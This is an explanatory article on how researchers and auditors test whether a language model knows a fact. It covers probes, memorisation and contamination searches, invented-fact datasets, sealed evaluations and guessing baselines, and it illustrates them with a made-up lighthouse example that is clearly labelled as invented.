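# When probes, canary strings and memorisation tests show that a language model knows a fact

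## What it can mean for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. People say that a model "knows" things because chatbots that run on such models answer many questions correctly. Researchers and auditors check this by questioning the model, looking for texts it memorised, planting strings in its training data and reading its internal state. These methods measure different things. A model can reproduce a sentence and still answer a question about it incorrectly, and its internal state can contain an answer that it never gives.

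### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Developers train the model by giving it the first part of a passage and having it predict the next token. They then adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning then changes the parameters again, in most chatbots towards answers that people rated highly. Nobody enters facts into a list, so whatever the model retains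 of a fact is somewhere in the parameters, in a form that people cannot read directly.

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model is asked for a name and gives "Edda" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, and "Quillan" a probability of 0.9 after "Edda". The probability of "Edda Quillan" is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often compare the average log probability per token instead.

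To make its prediction, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that each layer recomputes a token's numbers from its current numbers and those of the tokens before it. In "The earth is round", the word "round" therefore doesn't affect the activations for "The", and only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. This is why researchers looking for a model's judgement about a statement usually examine the activations for its last token.

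### Four kinds of test

A recall test gives the model a question or a sentence with a blank and checks the answer. Early studies counted one correct completion of "The capital of Germany is __" as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) criticises this standard because the same model may fill in Berlin there but Hamburg in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __".

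A memorisation test checks whether a model has memorised a particular text, not whether it knows the fact that the text states. The tester computes the probability that the model gives the text and compares it with the probabilities of similar texts that the model never saw. Without this comparison, a high probability is weak evidence of memorisation, because the text may just be predictable. Any competent model gives "all rights reserved" a high probability, for example. In the most direct version of the test, extraction, the tester gets the model to output the memorised text, for instance by supplying the first few words.

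Canaries are strings that people put into files to detect later, and they are of two kinds. A marker canary is a unique string in the files of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that lets developers find those files and filter them out of their training data. A planted canary is a string that researchers insert in the training data to measure how well the model memorises it. Because they draw it at random from a known set, they can compare it with all the strings in the set that they did not draw.

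A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that predicts a label from the model's activations alone. Researchers run many labelled statements through the model, for example half true and half false, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit the classifier to the labels and test it on statements they held back. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cut-off. Herrmann and Levinstein liken the procedure to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Probing requires access to the activations, which the owners of closed models do not normally give.

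### Error rates, p-values and AUC

All of these tests can mislead, and four statistical terms describe how badly. Suppose a memorisation test scores nine texts from 1 to 9, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of memorisation. Four of the texts are members, meaning they were in the training data, and the model memorised them. They score 9, 7, 6 and 4. The other five are non-members and score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The tester counts a score of 6 or more as a sign of memorisation.

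The false positive rate is the share of cases without memorisation that the test flags. Here one non-member in five reaches the cut-off of 6, so the rate is 20%. Power is the share of memorised cases that the test finds. Three members in four reach the cut-off, so power is 75%. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off and is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The member with score 9 outscores all five non-members, those with 7 and 6 outscore four each, and the one with 4 outscores three. That gives 16 of 20, or an AUC of 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. Even with an AUC of 0.8, a tester who tolerates no false positives must raise the cut-off to 9, and then finds only one memorised text in four.

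Suppose a tenth text, of unknown origin, scores 7. Its p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the model has not memorised the text. One of the five non-members scored at least 7. The usual cautious calculation counts the new text as a non-member too, which gives (1 + 1) / (5 + 1), or about 0.33. Even a score above all five would give only 1/6, and a tester needs at least 19 non-members before any result can reach the conventional level of 0.05. The probability that the model has memorised the text also depends on how common memorised texts are among those tested, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance of memorisation.

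### Five claims that go under one word

As an invented example, suppose a pamphlet on local history correctly states, "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse after the wreck of the Sorrel." Someone who says a model knows who designed the lighthouse may mean any of five things, and only some of them entail one another.

Saying that a model knows a fact may mean only that the fact was in its training data, which is called training exposure. If the fact comes from a pamphlet, the data need not include the pamphlet itself. A travel blog that quotes or paraphrases it is enough, and this is called incidental exposure. In either case, the model may or may not have retained the fact.

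Verbatim memorisation is a stronger claim about the text. A model has memorised the pamphlet's sentence if it gives the sentence a higher probability than ordinary predictability can explain, for instance by completing "after the wreck of the" with "Sorrel". Memorisation in training entails training exposure, because the model must have been trained on the sentence or a copy of it. It does not entail that the model can use the sentence in any other way, and the same model may name somebody else when asked which architect the people of Marrowick should thank for their lighthouse.

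A third speaker means that the model answers reliably. It names Quillan however the tester words the question, and it does not name her for lighthouses she had no part in. This is a stricter standard than memorisation, because reciting the answer after one particular opening is not enough. But meeting it proves less about the training data, because the model may have inferred the answer from a book that credits Quillan with every lighthouse on that coast, without any training text that mentions her and Marrowick together.

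A model can also know a fact in the sense that the fact can be decoded from its activations. For example, a probe that never trained on this fact classifies "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse" as true, and the same sentence with another architect's name as false. This is in one respect a weaker condition than answering reliably, because the activations can carry the information even when the model answers wrongly. A model that answers correctly must have something in its activations that leads to the answer, since it computes the answer from them, but a linear probe may not be able to detect it.

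The last claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its activations carry the information and its behaviour depends on it. If a researcher erases or reverses the information inside the model, the answers change. For example, when asked to plan an exhibition of Quillan's work, the unaltered model includes the lighthouse and the altered one leaves it out. Use therefore entails that the information is present, and adds a causal condition that no probe can establish just by reading activations.

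Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Benchmark designers worry about contamination, meaning training exposure to held-out test questions, because a high score may then reflect memory of the answers. A copyright investigator wants to know about training exposure and verbatim memorisation of a protected text, and has little interest in whether the model can name the architect of a lighthouse. For a privacy investigator, a correct answer about someone's home address is harmful however the model came by it. Those who check whether developers have removed hazardous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, have the hardest task, because they must show both that the model no longer gives the information and that nothing usable remains in the activations for further training to restore.

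### Which of the claims amount to knowledge

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of knowledge, belief and representation in models, and these accounts differ on what counts as each.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. They distrust a single generated answer because it varies with the wording of the question and the method for picking tokens. Instead, they take all plausible answers to a question, pair each correct one with each wrong one, and use a scoring method to give every answer a number. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number. In the lighthouse example, if the correct answers are "Edda Quillan" and "Quillan" and the wrong ones are three other architects, there are six pairs. If "Quillan" scores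 higher than all three wrong answers and "Edda Quillan" scores higher than only one, K is 4/6, or about 0.67. Full knowledge requires K = 1 for every wording of the question. The AUC uses the same count of pairs, which is applied here to one question at a time.

The definition always refers to a scoring method. An external method uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, and K then measures something close to reliable answers. An internal method may use the activations, usually through a probe that must not have been trained on the fact being tested, and K then measures decodable information. Gekhman and colleagues count both as knowledge. When internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge, they call the difference "hidden knowledge", and they report answers that a probe ranked first although the model never produced them. The definition doesn't consider training exposure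 or memorisation. It also doesn't require the model to know related facts, such as that Quillan was an architect, and the paper names this as a limitation. A strength of the definition is that ranking all the candidate answers to one question tests the particular fact more strictly than labelling single statements as true or false. A probe that labels single statements may only be picking up the model's uncertainty, and a model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

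Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, argues more boldly that decodable information is knowledge and that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He imagines boxes that are given hard logic puzzles, each asking for the true and false settings that satisfy a formula. One box answers in two nonsense words, "blep" and "fren", and a coin toss at the factory decided which means true. Hewitt thinks this box knows the solutions, because anyone who works out the code can read them off at once. Another box returns a unique serial number for each puzzle. He thinks it knows nothing, because the puzzle still has to be solved. In his view, neural networks are mostly like the first box. It does not matter to him whether a network uses the information in its own output, because engineers build other systems on top of the network, and those may use whatever is easy to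 extract.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. An investor can forecast very well by doing the opposite of each tip. Those forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and keeps buying stocks based on his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model that the model itself does not use. The example does not refute Hewitt, who is asking what others can get out of a network. But it does show that decodable information is the wrong evidence for a claim about what guides the model itself, which is what readers of an audit report will usually take "knows" to mean.

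Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the difference testable with three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding tests for information with a probe. If half the statements are true and half false, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each label. A probe whose average loss on fresh statements is 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. Harding tests for use by removing the information, leaving everything else as it was, and checking whether the output gets worse. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows how the later layers use the activations. Harding therefore proposes removing the information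 so that no plausible probe can recover it, with a preference for small and linear probes, and treating these probes as stand-ins for the later layers.

Harding writes mainly about grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, and offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. Levinstein and Herrmann propose applying them to truth. Decodable information then meets the criteria if the model also uses it and error is possible, but not on its own. An error would occur if, for example, the activations marked the sentence about Quillan as false and so led the model to a wrong answer.

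In their later paper Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more before they speak of belief. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what one decodes should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: "Quillan designed the lighthouse" and "Quillan did not design the lighthouse" should come out with opposite values, and a rewording should change nothing.
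- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for lighthouses, chemistry and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should draw on the representation when it computes its output.

They argue that accuracy alone is too weak, because in any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence alone is also too weak, since a property like "most Westerners believe it" can be nearly as consistent as truth. Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. The two philosophers concede that they include it partly for the investigator's convenience, and that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would still in some sense have beliefs. Of the five claims about the lighthouse, only use comes near their standard, and even use falls short until coherence and uniformity hold across many other statements, so testing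 a single fact cannot establish a belief of this kind.

They look inside the model because they consider its behaviour insufficient evidence, since it only produces text and cannot collect on a bet. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that premise. Smolin and Wilder adopt the philosophical view that a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. In three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments), they took 500 cases and gave each model 16 different requests about each case, including requests for a probability, a decision and a bet at stated odds. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses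 correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. On this account, consistent behaviour is enough for belief, so a model that names Quillan, bets on her and rejects a rival attribution believes that she designed the lighthouse, whatever its activations look like. However, the experiments tested judgements about material in the prompt, not facts retained from training, so applying the results to the lighthouse is an extrapolation.

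Fierro and colleagues start with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and translate each into a condition that one could test on a model.

| Definition, with the philosopher they take it from | A model knows a fact when | Nearest of the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the fact is true, and the model is confident of it, of everything it implies and of nothing that contradicts it | Reliable answers, extended to all consequences |
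| Justified true belief (Nozick) | the fact is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification | Reliable answers, together with training exposure to a text that states the fact, or with sound reasoning |
| Knowledge as a basic notion (Williamson) | the fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | On the loosest reading, a single assertion; on a stricter one, decodable information in a dedicated component |
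| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the fact is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at truth | Reliable answers and use, with the right kind of cause |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model probably has true belief of the fact and of the relevant facts that follow from it | Reliable answers, extended to relevant consequences |

The definitions can disagree about the same model. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes and added that they have fur, but it also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore fails the true-belief definition. It passes the successful-prediction definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right, and it passes the justification definition because it could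 explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. This is one example, based on a handful of questions to a model that is now old.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The definition by virtue had the most support, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing. It is also among the hardest to test, because nobody has settled what aiming at truth would look like inside a network. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. *The Polite Liar* (2025) sides with the sceptics and holds that models have no beliefs, but it still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge, by whether the model had grounds for them. On that view, if a model with no access to tracking data says a parcel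 will arrive tomorrow, the statement is unjustified even if the parcel arrives on time.

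## Establishing what the model saw in training

An auditor usually starts with the training data, because the other tests depend on it. If the data never mentioned who designed the Marrowick lighthouse, a correct answer must be an inference or a guess. The most direct way to establish what a model saw is to search its training data or control what goes into it. This is possible for the few open models whose developers publish their training corpus. For closed models, outsiders have to use statistical tests to infer what the model saw.

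### Searching for a text

A search needs a rule for what counts as the same text. Most rules use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A text counts as a member of the corpus if one of its n-grams, or a large enough share of them, appears there. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, and Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens when it checked Llama 3's. Searching for shorter runs flags more texts that share only a stock phrase, while searching for longer runs can miss copies with small edits.

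The table applies these two lengths to the invented sentence "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse after the wreck of the Sorrel." For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | 50-character rule | 8-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, quoted in a blog | 77 characters, 12 words | Finds it | Finds it |
| "Quillan built the Marrowick lighthouse after the wreck of the brig Sorrel." | 49 characters, 8 words | Misses it | Finds it |
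| "Edda Quillan drew up the plans for the light at Marrowick once the Sorrel had gone down." | 14 characters, 2 words | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Nach dem Untergang der Sorrel entwarf Edda Quillan den Leuchtturm von Marrowick." | 15 characters, 2 words | Misses it | Misses it |
| A forum post asking "Who designed the lighthouse at Marrowick?" and the reply "Quillan, after they lost a ship there." | 14 characters, 2 words | Misses it | Misses it |

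The paraphrase, the translation and the forum discussion all state who designed the lighthouse, so they are incidental exposure that both rules miss. An auditor can find them by searching for "Quillan" within a few sentences of "Marrowick" and reading the results. This works for rare names, but not for a text that calls her "the architect" or for a fact about someone with a common name like John Smith. A match is strong evidence of training exposure, but finding none shows only that the corpus lacks the text in a recognisable form.

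Some rules require a minimum share of matching n-grams, which makes them more tolerant of edits in long texts than in short ones. Suppose a rule flags a question if at least 80% of its 10-token runs occur in the corpus. A question of 60 tokens has 51 such runs. If the copy in the corpus has one different word near the middle, ten runs no longer match, and the remaining 41 (80.4%) are just enough. A second different word far from the first leaves 31 runs (61%), and the search misses the copy. The lighthouse sentence has only three runs of ten words, and one change near the middle breaks all three.

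Exact matching can also miss texts that a model has effectively learned. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with texts that never occur verbatim in the training data. The model still completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, presumably because it had trained on close variants. Exact matching would classify these sequences as non-members, and an auditor who used them as examples of unseen text would underestimate what the model had memorised.

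### Search tools for open corpora

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram, one of the standard tools, sorts all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. This index is very large, but *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) reduces it to 44% of the size of the corpus by compressing the text and the index together. It counts how often a string appears and retrieves the documents that contain it, and anyone can use it through a website. Both tools find only exact matches.

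In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) present a tool that also finds near matches. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. It accepts swapped, added or missing words as long as the overall similarity stays above a threshold. They tested it on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web text, where 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index for this collection takes up 21.6 terabytes, so few auditors could host it themselves, but an online version is available for smaller corpora. Auditors still have to read the results, because a search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns "olympics silver medalist", which would be evidence for a different fact.

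Yoneda and colleagues then searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them. The near-match search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand. Eighteen of the 29 were the same question with small changes. For example, one physics question is about how charges flow in direct current, and the corpus has nearly the same sentence with the answer, "in one direction". The other eleven were the same problem with different numbers, such as a puzzle about finding two numbers from their sum and difference, which appears in the corpus with a worked solution.

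Twenty-nine extra questions are only about 1% of the total. Near copies may be rare, or the tool may miss most paraphrases. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers checked only what the tool had flagged. The tool compares texts word by word and in order, so it doesn't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss the last three texts in the table above. Also, a match in FineWeb-Edu shows that a model saw the text in training only if the model was trained on that dataset.

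### LUMOS: comparing seen and unseen facts

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a searchable corpus to study how training exposure affects what models answer and what probes find in their activations. They tested OLMo 2, a family of open models with published training data, at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They took passages from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers in the corpus, identified the people, places and concepts in them, and counted how often each name occurs in the whole corpus. Another language model used these passages to write multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers could then compare frequent entities with entities that occur exactly once.

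For unseen facts, Ye and colleagues used questions about events after 25 March 2025, which they give as the release cutoff of OLMo 2. Some came from RealTime QA, a set of questions about the news, and others from Wikipedia articles on current events. Because a model might answer some of these from older knowledge, they asked each of the three models every question 11 times, without answer options, and dropped any question that a model got right even once. Their main results use the filtered questions, and an appendix gives the results without the filter.

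The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average score of a linear probe in brackets. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic papers | 75.5 (80.2) | 79.8 (76.2) | 83.0 (71.3) |
| Seen, web and Wikipedia | 70.1 (83.3) | 74.3 (82.5) | 80.2 (78.3) |
| Seen, frequent entities | 86.5 (82.3) | 87.7 (82.8) | 92.2 (72.3) |
| Seen, entities that occur once | 53.6 (84.3) | 60.9 (82.2) | 68.2 (84.3) |
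| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 33.9 (60.9) | 38.2 (50.8) | 43.6 (50.6) |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 32.9 (64.3) | 36.4 (59.5) | 43.8 (51.1) |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, unfiltered | 24.6 (41.6) | 32.0 (55.7) | 41.8 (51.2) |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 47.5 (80.8) | 52.6 (82.7) | 60.5 (83.0) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that training exposure limits factual accuracy and that larger models do not overcome this limit. They also conclude that models store rare facts they fail to express, because the smallest model has a probe score of 84% but an accuracy of 54% for entities that occur once. The first conclusion is partly right, but the size of the effect depends on the filter. The evidence for the second is weaker than these percentages suggest.

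Removing questions that the models can answer necessarily lowers their measured accuracy. Suppose that a model can answer 20 out of 100 four-choice questions from older knowledge and guesses the other 80. Its accuracy is (20 + 0.25 × 80) / 100, or 40%. If the filter removes the 20 questions, accuracy falls to 25%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that filtering only the unseen questions exaggerates the difference between seen and unseen facts. Without the filter, the 32B model's accuracy on current events rises from 43.8% to 60.5%, and its gap with the seen web questions shrinks from 36 to 20 points. Similarly, when the model judges whether its own answers are correct, it is right about 54% of the time on filtered unseen questions, which is close to chance, and about 65% of the time on unfiltered ones.

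RealTime QA shows the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy on the filtered questions at every model size. The filter alone could cause this only if the models, when given four options, did especially badly on the questions they had been able to answer without options. This is implausible, and the paper does not explain the pattern, so the RealTime QA figures need to be read with caution. Still, on both unfiltered sets, accuracy at all three sizes is about 20 points or more lower than on seen questions.

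Even this remaining difference is not purely an effect of exposure, because the seen and unseen questions have different authors and subjects. The maths part of the study makes a closer comparison, between the training and test sets of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. OLMo 2's training data included the training set but not the test set. The 32B model solved 90.1% of the seen problems and 87.6% of the unseen ones at the first attempt. But solving these problems depends more on method than on remembering particular facts, so the small difference doesn't show that exposure matters little for facts.

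The probe estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, and Ye and colleagues average these estimates over the correct answers only. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%, so the score alone doesn't show that the activations distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and comparing it with an accuracy of 54% is misleading. On unfiltered current events, the score is as high as on seen facts, even though the events happened after the cutoff.

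The study's second classifier allows a fairer comparison because it uses the activations to pick the best of the four options. For entities that occur once, it picked the correct option 75.7% of the time in the 7B model, against 53.6% for the model itself. This supports the idea that the model stores facts it doesn't express. But on unfiltered current events, the classifier was right 67.1% of the time, against 47.5% for the model. It must have used something other than memory of those events, perhaps older knowledge or wrong options that were easy to spot, and it may have used the same cues for the rare entities.

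The exposure counts are also approximate. Ye and colleagues count exact names, so an entity counted once may appear again under a nickname or another spelling. They note that string matching misses paraphrases.

### Three ways to obtain unseen facts

A search cannot prove that a fact is absent from a corpus, so researchers use facts that the model could not have encountered, such as events after the training cutoff or invented facts. They can also train a model themselves and choose which facts to insert and withhold.

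Using events after the cutoff is the easiest of the three options and the only one that tests real facts in a finished model. But the cutoff date is hard to establish. Developers usually state one cutoff for all their data, but the effective cutoff can differ between sources. If a corpus that runs to December includes a copy of Wikipedia from April, the model has seen less about the summer than the stated date suggests. The model may also have seen facts from after the stated cutoff if developers added later texts during fine-tuning. The release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later updates the model under the same name.

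Even with the right date, some events are predictable. Newspapers name the candidates long before an election, and a model that knows them can often pick the winner from four options. Questions about a later year also involve different people and subjects, so lower accuracy may mean that the questions are harder. Similarly, probes may learn to recognise dates and topics rather than facts.

Invented facts avoid the problem of dates. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up events and write about each of them in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents and tried to answer them with and without the relevant document. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers kept only the questions it could not answer without the document. They then trained Llama and Gemma models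 on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Before this training, the models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document when given the preceding text, which confirms that they had not seen the documents before.

Other models may be able to guess answers that GPT-4o could not. A model can also learn general patterns in the invented events, such as which kinds of names and outcomes recur, and answer more questions correctly without remembering any particular event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report some evidence of this. Researchers can check for it by training a model on two thirds of the events and asking about the remaining third, where any improvement must come from general patterns. Invented facts are also useful only for a limited time, because once the documents are online, developers may include them in the training data of later models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues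 published their method along with the data so that others can generate new events.

The experiments also showed that the models' answers improved least after training on plain lists of the invented facts, and more after training on the varied documents. Finding a single bare statement of a fact in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned it.

Controlling the training run gives the strongest evidence of what a model saw. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained a small OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, running ten experiments at once that together changed 1.8% of the data. The original OLMo 2 model was equivalent except that it saw none of the inserted text. When researchers ask both models the same questions, a difference in accuracy cannot come from the questions' difficulty or topic.

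One experiment inserted texts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often the texts appeared. By the end, this probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. Another experiment inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers. Four repetitions raised accuracy on these questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. So even proven contamination may have almost no effect on a score if the model saw the questions only a few times.

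Running ten experiments together saves money, but one insertion may affect another's result. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by continuing to train existing models on the inserted data and found negligible effects. Their largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, so the number of repetitions needed may be quite different in much larger commercial models. Withholding a real fact is harder than inserting an invented one, because researchers must find and remove every paraphrase, translation and discussion of it. Deleting particular texts and retraining is more practical, and is mainly useful for testing whether the model memorised those texts.

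### Sealed tests

Test questions can enter the training data after someone has used them, so evaluators try to keep them secret. This is easy with an open model, which they can run on their own computers. With a closed model, they normally send the questions to the company that owns it and have to trust any promise it makes not to store them.

Google DeepMind tried to reduce this dependence in a pilot announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Evaluators could not see the parameters of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test runs in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it.

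1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there.
2. Both parties compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on.
3. Google uploads the model and the evaluators upload their questions, all in encrypted form. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden, and approves it.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

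AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The questions concern hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can run on a commercial model but does not show whether earlier benchmark results were inflated.

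The procedure still requires some trust in Google. Part of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the code. Google's own services also sign and verify the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues name both as problems for future work.

Sealing a test keeps the wording of its questions secret, but it cannot establish that the model has never seen the answers. If an evaluator writes a new question about the Marrowick lighthouse and keeps it sealed, the model may still have trained on a travel blog that contains the answer. To rule out training exposure to the facts themselves, a sealed test also needs invented facts or events that happened after the model's training data was collected.

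Finally, the auditor must switch off web search and retrieval (any system that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt). Otherwise a correct answer may come from a page the system just found. With an open model, it is enough to run the model without these tools on a computer disconnected from the internet. With a closed model, the auditor can select a mode without tools, but the provider may still add recent information to the prompt without showing it. The auditor can check for this by asking for details nobody could have predicted, such as yesterday's closing prices of ten obscure shares. If the answers are right, the model is getting information from somewhere other than its training. Wrong answers are less conclusive, because some systems search the web only for certain questions.

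## Asking for the fact and ruling out guesses and inference

With web search and retrieval switched off, a model has only its parameters and the prompt. A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model learned the fact, because it could have guessed or inferred the answer. The answer "Edda Quillan" is strong evidence of knowledge only if a model that hadn't learned the fact would rarely give it. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how often such a model would be right.

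### Other routes to a correct answer

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without knowing the fact is to guess. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and over 100 such questions it has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of getting 33 or more right. If the question has no options, the model is very unlikely to guess "Edda Quillan", because it would have to pick her from thousands of architects. Repeated attempts make a lucky answer more likely. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right and the auditor accepts one correct answer out of ten attempts, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

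A model may also give the most common answer for that type of question. Suppose Quillan designed 60 of the 100 lighthouses in a test. A model that names her every time scores 60% without knowing anything about the individual lighthouses. The auditor should report that 60% next to the model's score, and check whether the model also names Quillan for the other 40.

A model can guess some facts from names, such as that a composer with an Italian name came from Rome, or that a Quillan designed the Quillan Tower. To test for this, the auditor can ask for the birthplace of an invented composer with a similar name. If the model answers "Rome" just as confidently, the name is enough to explain the first answer.

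In a multiple-choice test, the model can eliminate options. If a four-option question about who designed a Victorian lighthouse includes two living architects, a model that recognises them can rule them out and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. Wrong options should therefore come from the same period, place and profession as the right one. Showing the model the options without the question is a useful check, because accuracy above 25% means the options contain clues to the answer.

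Hints in the prompt also make a correct guess more likely. "Which woman designed the Marrowick lighthouse?" rules out most Victorian architects, and an earlier question about Quillan in the same conversation makes her name a more probable answer. A control prompt replaces "Marrowick" with the name of an invented lighthouse and keeps every other word the same. If the model still answers "Quillan", the answer doesn't depend on the lighthouse.

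Deduction is the hardest of these explanations to exclude. For example, a model could deduce that a lighthouse is Quillan's from the book that credits Quillan with every lighthouse on that coast. The best protection is to test facts that can't be deduced from others, such as a randomly chosen date.

### One question in five wordings

Auditors often ask a question in several wordings to make it less likely that a model passes by luck. Suppose they ask a four-option question in five paraphrases, and the model doesn't know the answer. If it makes a new guess each time, the chance of five correct answers is 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If it makes one guess and repeats it, the chance is 1 in 4. The last column of the table is for a model that repeats its first guess on half the questions and makes a new guess each time on the other half.

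| Correct answers out of five | New guess each time | Same guess each time | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.1% | 25% | 12.5% |
| At least four | 1.6% | 25% | 13.3% |
| At least three | 10.4% | 25% | 17.7% |

A model often repeats a guess because every paraphrase contains the same cue. If "Quillan" is the only one of the four names that sounds local, it sounds local however the auditor words the question. The five answers are therefore not independent, and in the half-and-half case the correlation between any two of them is 0.5. By the standard formula, five such answers give the auditor as much information about the model's accuracy as about 1.7 independent ones (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

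Shuffling the options removes only the dependence between answers that comes from option position, such as a habit of choosing B. To measure the rest, the auditor can ask the same five paraphrases about facts that the model can't know. If it gets all five right for 24 of 200 invented lighthouses, the false positive rate is 12%, which replaces the 1 in 1,024 expected from independent guesses among four options. The auditor still needs paraphrases to check whether the model answers reliably across wordings.

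### Fill-in-the-blank tests

The best evidence that these explanations matter comes from LAMA, an early benchmark of factual recall. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) took facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database. It used one template for each type of fact, such as "Dante was born in __", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the correct word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best model, BERT-large, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, got 32.3% right on the largest set, which had 34,039 facts.

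Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%. This baseline is strict because it picks the most common answer using the test's own answers. The averages combine very different results for different types of fact. For capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% against a baseline of 1.8%, which is hard to explain without knowledge. For facts where many subjects share an answer, such as birthplaces, it scored 34.2% against 23.9%. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that the model might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

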